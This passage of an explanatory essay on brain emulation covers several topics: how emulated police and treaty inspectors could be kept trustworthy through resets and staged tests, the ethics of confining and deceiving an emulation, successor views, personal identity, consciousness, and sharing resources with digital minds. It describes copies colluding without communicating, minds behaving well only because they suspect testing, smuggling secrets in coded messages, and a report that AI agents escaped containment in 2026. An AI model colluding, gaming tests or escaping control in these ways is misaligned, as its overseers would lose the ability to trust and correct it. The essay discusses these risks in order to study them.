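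A project could publish its emulation software for inspection while keeping the brain scans private. But open code would make it easier for other groups to edit their own emulations, so people who fear runaway editing have a reason to oppose publishing it even if the computers are secure.

If purpose-built AI comes first, emulations will also have to withstand attacks by other machines. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, one contributor suggests that a highly competent AI could hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily.

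### Police and inspectors who never change

Shulman's method of resetting emulations to a saved state would give errors in the update rules little time to build up and would limit the effects of isolation and power. Before relying on an officer's saved state, examiners would test copies of her with psychological questions and staged temptations while observing activity in the software.

Shulman adds safeguards for the joint teams of treaty inspectors from rival countries. Each team runs inside a published program that protects its members from tampering, and everyone can check what the others see and hear. Any member can alert the outside world without the others' permission. Messages must be short and public so nobody can use them to smuggle out secrets in code.

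The same method could sustain a dictatorship. Shulman notes that a government could create a police copy for each of the other residents and watch everyone in great detail. A dictator with human officers has to worry that they will refuse an order, change sides or grow old. An emulated officer saved when she would obey any order could be restored a century later, just as obedient. Shulman counts a permanent totalitarian state as an existential risk in itself.

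The police could protect a constitution or a tyrant, depending on who chose the saved officer and controlled the resets. Even well-meant choices could cause problems if nobody revised them. If a government had saved copies of its police officers in 1850 and kept using them unrevised, they would have judged every later reform by the moral views of 1850.

Resets would also prevent officers from learning. Suppose a trick has a one in 10,000 chance of fooling a given officer. A criminal who tries it on a varied police force will almost always fail. But if every officer is a copy of one person, and the criminal steals a copy, he can try thousands of tricks on it in private. Once he finds one that works, it will probably work on most of the force, and the officers will not remember it after they are reset. The police could use copies of many people and update the saved versions regularly, but they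 would have to test every update.

Copies might also protect one another without communicating. Oesterheld imagines twenty identical emulations, each of whom can give something up to benefit the others. If each expects the others to reason as she does, she may decide to do so. This would help a team cooperate, but a guard watching her own copies might ignore a theft because she expects them to do the same for her. Oesterheld doubts this kind of reasoning would matter much in practice. Shulman's joint teams would reduce the danger anyway, because they combine copies of people with different loyalties.

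### Testing an emulation and testing an AI

Developers can save, copy and rerun both emulations and purpose-built AI, so they can run experiments on them that would be impossible on a living person. If an emulation behaves well in 3,000 independent staged situations, the examiners can be 95 per cent confident that she would misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations. That result is useful but not enough for mass copying, because a million copies that each faced one such situation a day could still commit almost 1,000 betrayals a day.

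Testing emulations would also be expensive. At $8,000 per subjective hour, 3,000 one-hour tests would cost $24 million, and observing how an emulation changes over one subjective year would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million. AI models are much cheaper to run, so their developers can afford far more tests.

Engineers have years of practice examining and altering language models, and none with human emulations. But an examiner who knows that the person emulated was vain or devoted to her children would have a good idea of which temptations to test. According to AISafety.info, AI built from emulations would probably be easier to align in some ways, but it is unclear whether emulations would be more predictable than AI designed by competent, careful programmers.

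Both kinds of mind might behave well only because they suspected they were being tested. In 2026 capable AI agents got out of the environments that developers had built to contain them, so confining a clever emulation in software may also be harder than it seems. An emulation of a security engineer, for example, would already know some ways to try to escape.

### When safety measures would wrong a person

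The more an emulation resembles a human, the more reason there is to think she can be wronged. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual ways of making AI safe would wrong an emulation like Emma. In their story, the company erases her memories and deletes unsatisfactory copies of her. It deceives her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. It also makes her feel fear whenever she has forbidden thoughts, until she stops having them.

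Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, knowing how it will treat her. It then destroys, hurts, deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her, holds back her abilities and gives her no political voice. They don't predict that every emulation will suffer all ten or claim that ethical treatment is impossible. There may also be harms nobody has thought of, because Emma's mind could enter states that no human brain has been in.

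Emma might not be conscious, but Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. In the last stage of testing, her copies live through about 10 billion subjective years, so even a 1 per cent chance means an expected 100 million years of treating a being with such interests this way. Nobody could afford tests on this scale at early hardware prices, but they would become possible if prices fell far enough.

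Compensating Emma for her suffering with pleasure would not settle the matter either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having helped a colleague get a raise doesn't justify punching her. Pleasure for later copies would not help those the company had already deleted. Wages would not make Emma's work fair if she could neither leave nor spend them. Saving copies instead of deleting them might help, but someone would have to decide which versions to save and make sure nobody deleted them later.

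A company might instead argue that if it treated Emma well, a less scrupulous rival would win the race. Bradley and Saad reply that companies create the race by reasoning this way. They are similarly sceptical that harsh methods are necessary to protect humanity, since Emma is dangerous only because the company chose to build her. This is a strong reply to a company that can still decide not to build her, but a weaker one to a government that finds a stolen emulation already running, since confining the emulation may be the only way to protect people.

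Engineers might try to create an emulation who is glad to be used. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wants above all to dive into the sun for science. Sun Probe has this wish from the beginning, but the company has to shape Emma's wishes, and that process needs justifying. Her consent would come too late to justify the process, and it would not be informed if her tests depended on deceiving her.

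A faithful copy of one volunteer could avoid part of this problem, because the volunteer could consent before the scan. She could agree that some of her assignments as an emulation would be tests, just as airport security staff take the job knowing that testers will sometimes try to smuggle fake weapons past them. Once emulated, she would know what she was and where she was running, but not which assignments were real. She would therefore have a reason to behave well in all of them, and her operator would not have to deceive her about her whole life.

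The volunteer's consent would not bind the emulation forever. She would remember agreeing but might find the life unbearable and want to stop. Her operator could then pause her, though Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo, asks whether we would store an unwanted emulation indefinitely. He also warns that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express her wishes, so the operator and volunteer would need to agree in advance which signs of distress would end a run.

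The table shows which controls could survive these objections in a milder form.

| Control | Main wrong | Version that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Staged tests | Deception | Unannounced tests that the volunteer accepted in advance |
| Monitoring | Surveillance | Monitoring of her work, with her knowledge |
| A closed environment | Confinement | A fixed term, with outside review |
| Resetting and deleting copies | Destruction | Short shifts for people who accept deletion; otherwise pausing |
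| Changing her goals | Brainwashing | Only changes that she understands and requests |
| Limiting her abilities | Stunting | Limits on copying and network access that leave her mind alone |

Bradley and Saad would object to confinement even for a fixed term, because they think imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside. But governments sometimes quarantine healthy people who may have caught a dangerous disease, and many of us accept this if it is brief and humane. An emulation who volunteered for a fixed term would have less reason to complain than people in quarantine do, though an indefinite term would be much harder to defend.

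These milder controls would also be less effective. An emulation who knows her operator is monitoring her may hide her intentions, and one who can refuse changes to her goals may keep dangerous goals. The controls are therefore best suited to a small number of emulations with limited powers, and would not make it safe to put one lineage in charge of an army.

For developers who cannot meet these conditions, Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI and emulations until there is an adequate plan for safety and ethical treatment. They concede that this may be unrealistic, and also propose research funding, legal protections, bans on particular designs, and taxes that rise the more signs a system shows of having interests and the worse it is treated.

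Any legal protection for emulations would need independent enforcement, because an operator could ignore an emulation's complaint and restore a copy saved before the complaint was made. The restored copy would not know about it. Inspectors would have to keep their own record of every copy and reset, on computers that the operator could not alter.

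## Whether replacement by digital minds would be a catastrophe

Even if emulations were trustworthy and we treated them well, there might eventually be no biological humans left. Some people think everything that matters about us would end with the last human body, while others would see the emulations as one more generation taking over from its parents.

### The case for digital successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the successor view its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to surpass humans at every kind of work, and regarded them as our descendants because they would grow out of our culture and carry on what we had started. He also thought people could join them, and imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a simulation, one layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake.

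Hanson argues that our distant ancestors would find many of our values appalling, and that our biological descendants will probably differ from us just as much. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of descendants who are unlike us. If it would not be a catastrophe for our human great-grandchildren to think differently from us, he sees little reason to call it one when our descendants are artificial.

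Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a current defender of the view. He argues that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain the most power. He adds that we can choose to think of those beings as our offspring and be proud of them. But an inevitable event can still be terrible, so the case for welcoming succession depends on the comparison with offspring.

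That comparison suits emulations better than purpose-built AI. An emulated person would remember her mother's voice and laugh at the same jokes as before. An essay on the IEET website points out that Linnaeus named our species *Homo sapiens* for the character of our minds, not our bodies, and asks whether such a mind might do better outside the body of an upright ape. If we value humanity for its curiosity, affection and humour, and emulations have all of these, it is hard to say what would be lost when the last biological human died.

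### The case for keeping humanity

Emulations who took humans' property, or outbid them for land and food, would be dispossessing people who had never agreed to it, much as children would if they threw their parents out of the house instead of waiting to inherit it. However good the emulations' lives were, they would not compensate the people pushed aside. This objection is to how the replacement happens, so it does not apply if people freely choose to have fewer children and the biological population dwindles over many generations.

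Other critics object to the replacement itself. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that if we create beings who can benefit more from resources than we can, we may owe them those resources, to humanity's detriment. Agar thinks this gives humans a moral reason not to create them, even if an impartial observer would want them to exist. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, similarly defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us, and suggested that the only question left for humans would be which side they are on.

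Shulman and Bostrom accept that communities may be entitled to favour their own members, as countries do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But they warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They also note that favouring those close to us might not exclude digital minds, who could be our colleagues and assistants. Emulations could also be our relatives. A man whose wife had uploaded might feel more loyalty to her than to billions of strangers with bodies.

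Humanity could have a value that no successor would replace, just as people who love an old cathedral would not let a developer demolish it to build a better one. Emulations might have no childhoods, no ageing bodies and little connection with other animals, and someone could reasonably think that a world without these things would be poorer. This is a good reason to ensure that some people go on living biological lives, but a much weaker reason to stop others from uploading.

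### Whether a person survives being copied

If uploading preserves the person, people who feared replacement could become emulations themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that connects someone today with someone next year. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, with both patients waking up remembering the same life. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people. But it would be strange to regard a double success as death, so Parfit concluded that strict identity is not what matters. On this view, a faithful emulation preserves what does.

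Chalmers uses a story to present the case that an uploaded copy is a different person from the original. Dave uploads without any damage to his brain. Afterwards, BioDave goes home to Dave's family and DigiDave wakes up in a computer. Most of us would say that BioDave owns Dave's house and DigiDave does not, because BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

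One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, so DigiDave, the digital copy, is Dave only if there is no BioDave, the biological original. But this makes Dave's survival as DigiDave depend on what happens to someone else. Parfit's reply seems better because it allows Dave to survive as both, though it doesn't settle which of them would own his property.

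Chalmers then argues for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with circuits that do exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. If one did, the surgeons could divide it into smaller steps until Dave's death depended on a single neuron, and brains lose neurons all the time. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he presumably also survives if it takes hours or minutes, and perhaps if it happens all at once.

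A pessimist can reject the last step. When sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, most of us think they still have the same ship, but a shipyard that builds a perfect duplicate has made a new one. The intermediate stages may matter for people too. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he is reasonably confident only about gradual replacement and would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain all at once. He is unsure about the kind of route to emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, which involves slicing up a dead brain and scanning it.

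Most philosophers are more pessimistic. In a 2020 survey of about 1,000 philosophers, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27 per cent thought it was survival. In 2009, slightly more philosophers regarded the teleporter described earlier as survival than as death. The difference may be due to doubts about whether an upload would be conscious, since the teleporter makes another living brain and uploading does not. Answers about the teleporter also depended heavily on theories of personal identity. Of those who held a psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view.

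Specialists with more reason for hope also disagree. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. The respondents considered emulation the revival method most likely to be developed first, but were divided on whether it would really bring anyone back. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that it would, and compare it to regaining consciousness after a coma. Wang (2026) argues that even if an upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me", because consciousness is embedded in the particular conditions that produce it. That would explain why a scan doesn't preserve the person, but anyone who accepts this argument also has to explain why we survive the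 ordinary replacement of matter in our brains.

Science might one day bear on this disagreement. Kent compares personal identity to fatherhood before genetics. If a woman had had several partners, people could reasonably have said that the father was the man who took on the role. The discovery of DNA added a fact that many people care about, although it didn't force anyone to redefine fatherhood. A future theory of consciousness might likewise reveal something that leads most people to accept or reject uploading, which is a reason not to hurry into an irreversible scan.

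If the pessimists are right, a person who uploads at forty may be giving up forty years of life, while someone who uploads on her deathbed gives up a few days. Waiting would therefore remove most of the personal risk, at least for people who want to live a full biological life first.

### Whether emulations would be conscious

Replacement by emulations would be much worse if they felt nothing. Nobody knows how a silicon chip could produce conscious experience, but as Chalmers points out, nobody knows how neurons produce it either. He argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious, again by imagining a brain being replaced part by part. Each new part responds to every signal as the old part did, so the person goes on talking and acting as she would have anyway. Meanwhile, her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay the same.

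If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single part would have switched off a whole mind. Surgeons could divide that part into ten smaller ones and replace them in turn. Either consciousness would fade over the ten steps, or replacing one of the smaller parts would switch it off, and they could divide that part too. If consciousness never faded, a single neuron or a piece of one would eventually make the difference between a rich inner life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

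If her consciousness faded gradually, at some point she would see only in black and white but describe a sunset in full colour, and sincerely believe what she said. She would reason as well as ever but be completely mistaken about her own experience. Chalmers also finds this implausible, and concludes that her consciousness would probably stay the same throughout. If so, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

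The main objection is that consciousness may be biological. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that it is a property of living systems, not of computation. On his view, a simulated brain need not feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Someone who agrees with him can accept that the half-replaced woman would describe the sunset perfectly. Her new parts pass on the same signals as the old ones, so she would say the same words whether or not she still saw the colours. Since her testimony is no evidence that she sees them, the argument from her case depends on how hard it is to believe that she could be so wrong about her own experience.

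People can be very wrong about their experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can still see. Chalmers's defenders can reply that these patients' reasoning is usually impaired, whereas the woman's is not. That makes her case stranger than theirs, but does not show that it is impossible.

Replacing neurons with circuits also differs from running a brain as software. The circuits have the same physical connections as the neurons, but a chip in a data centre may calculate one neuron's activity and then another's, and the chips are wired nothing like a brain. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical organisation of the hardware, so under that theory a person might remain conscious with artificial neurons in her head but not as a program on ordinary chips. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory partly because it allows a system's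 degree of consciousness to have almost nothing to do with its psychology. They think a plausible theory should help explain why we talk about consciousness.

In the 2020 survey, 39 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it. The survey had no separate question about emulations. Chalmers's argument gives some reason to be more confident that emulations would be conscious, but only if they are close copies. If engineers compressed an emulation to a thousandth of its original size, it would no longer have a part to match each part of the brain, so the argument would not cover it.

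If everyone uploaded, emulations settled the galaxy, and Seth were right, there would be billions of worlds with concerts, marriages and funerals where nobody felt anything. The emulations would insist that they were conscious, just as we do. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, hardly anyone will seriously doubt that uploads are conscious. He thinks the doubt will come to seem like believing that people of another ethnicity are zombies. He may be right about how people will react, but they would react the same way if uploads felt nothing. A mistaken belief that uploads are conscious could therefore become harder to correct as more people uploaded.

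### Whether their welfare would count for more than ours

If emulations are conscious, they might have such strong claims to resources that little would remain for us. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick had called such a being a "utility monster" and used it to argue against utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to make sacrifices for the monster.

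Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways. They might need less energy to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They could also run faster and fit more life into each year. Designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or make the pleasures stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our pains more intense than our pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Designers could create minds whose joys were as intense as our worst agonies. If well-being consists in getting what you want, they could create minds whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

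A faithful emulation would start with ordinary human pleasures and wants. She could benefit from speed and low running costs only once hardware became cheap. At the estimated early price of $8,000 per subjective hour, one hour of her life would cost as much as about three months for the human lawyer in Hanson's example, who needs $600 a week. Early emulations would therefore be very inefficient at turning resources into well-being. They would become super-beneficiaries only if computing costs fell several thousandfold or engineers made large changes to the emulations' minds.

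*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises further doubts. Many digital minds would together have large claims, but this doesn't make any one of them a super-beneficiary. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life if a good one requires a balance of friendship, knowledge and achievement. The intensity of pleasures in different minds is also notoriously hard to compare.

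Digital minds could cause trouble by their numbers alone, even if none were super-beneficiaries. Suppose a government divides $80 trillion a year equally among 8 billion humans, giving each $10,000. If 800 billion digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets $99. The digital minds might live on that, but the humans would starve. The *Questions* essay answers that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people extra support and hardly anyone considers this unfair. Humans could likewise get more because they need more. Unequal payments would help for a while, but if digital minds could go on copying themselves without limit, even small payments to each would eventually use up the money.

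Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. They imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would then probably require parents to show they could support their children, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their duplicates. Rules we would accept for ourselves in these circumstances would not be unfair to digital minds. This test is especially important for emulations, because Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their substrate.

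Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over resources. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of everything and humans get 0.01 per cent. To a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's economy.

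The *Questions* essay complains that the 90 per cent figure is unexplained. The figure is believable only if extra wealth almost stops helping people beyond some point. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount, or one step, to human well-being. Giving up 99.99 per cent of the wealth then lowers humans' well-being by four steps. For that to be only a tenth of their well-being, keeping everything would have to put them forty steps above a life barely worth living, which would take 10⁴⁰ times the wealth of such a life. But the compromise doesn't depend on this figure, since most people would be very happy to be a hundred times richer.

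Making the compromise last would be harder. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could happen as often as they have historically, but in the subjective time of digital minds. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed and had one such upheaval every hundred subjective years, a human would have to get through 800 of them in an eighty-year life. Bostrom and Shulman propose, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds who want to protect the arrangement. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway, so they may be entitled to choose considerate ones. But an emulation already has preferences, and changing them without her agreement would be the brainwashing discussed in the last section. It would be better to emulate people who already want humans to do well.

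More emulated lives may not always be better. Kent imagines that we can either run one woman's life many times, with every thought and event identical, or run the lives of many different people. Repeating the life of the one woman, Alice, would take fewer resources, since it needs only one scan. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If that makes them twice as valuable, the most efficient way to fill the galaxy with value may be to run Alice's best week over and over. Many of us would think this wasted almost all of the galaxy's potential, even if Alice enjoyed every minute.

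### A peaceful replacement in four versions

Imagine a two-century transition, without wars or massacres, that begins with eight billion biological humans and ends with none. In the chosen version, people upload when they are old, raise digital children, and can remain biological without penalty. In the forced version, governments ban biological births and require everyone to upload at seventy. In either version, the emulations who inherit the world may be conscious and living well, or they may feel nothing. The table applies Bostrom's test of whether intelligent life survives and keeps its potential.

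| | People chose it | People were forced |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious emulations, living well | Neither an existential catastrophe nor clearly a wrong | A grave wrong, but not an existential catastrophe |
| Emulations that feel nothing | An existential catastrophe, if value requires experience | The same catastrophe, and a grave wrong as well |

The successor view is most attractive when people choose to be replaced by conscious emulations. Intelligent life then keeps its potential whether or not the people who upload survive. If Parfit is right, almost nobody has died. If the pessimists about copying are right, the people who uploaded were wrong to expect to survive, but they were near the end of their lives and left behind people who loved the same things.

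A free choice to upload probably wouldn't be unanimous. If one person in a thousand refused, and the refusers had families large enough to double their numbers every 25 years, eight million people would become about two billion in two centuries. If no biological humans were left by then, we should suspect that something had made refusal very difficult. Perhaps land had become too expensive, or every job and every friend was online. The IEET essay regards "adaptive preference formation", in which people's wishes adjust to their circumstances, as our primary existential risk. A good test of whether people really chose to upload would be how well they could have lived if they had refused.

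Forcing people to upload into good, conscious lives would be one of the worst crimes in history, but it would not by itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The 1948 Genocide Convention covers measures intended to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so replacement could involve genocide even if nobody were killed. *Endgame Philosophy* criticises existential risk studies for paying very little attention to research on genocide, and partly blames Bostrom's narrow terms. His definition identifies threats to the whole future, and it would be a mistake to use it to rank crimes. A government that could force eight billion people to upload might also be able to keep its power forever. If it did, and its rule wasted most of the future's potential, the replacement would be an existential catastrophe.

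If the emulations feel nothing, the definition alone doesn't settle whether replacement would be a catastrophe. Intelligent life has not died out, because the emulations can still prove theorems and build cities. Whether it has lost its potential depends on what that potential was for. Most people would say that a galaxy without joy or love has lost nearly everything. Someone who thinks that knowledge and beauty are valuable even if nobody experiences them would say that part of the value remains. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might prefer a galaxy without feeling to ours. In the version where everyone chooses replacement, their consent doesn't change the size of the loss, because they agreed to a future they believed they would experience.

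Under this definition, keeping things as they are could also be a catastrophe. Shulman and Bostrom note that on views that give great weight to creating good new lives, failing to populate the future with super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. On those views, eight billion contented humans who banned emulation forever would have caused one. People who think morality is about making people happy, but gives us no reason to create more happy people, would see nothing wrong with the ban. But a strict version of their view implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet, and few of us can accept that.

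The catastrophe also has to be permanent. If a few million people went on living biological lives, a galaxy of unconscious emulations would still contain some experience, and those people could benefit if researchers eventually discovered the mistake. If the economy had grown as much as Shulman and Bostrom expect, supporting them would take much less than the 0.01 per cent in the pair's compromise. That is little enough to make the precaution worthwhile even for people who are almost certain that emulations are conscious.
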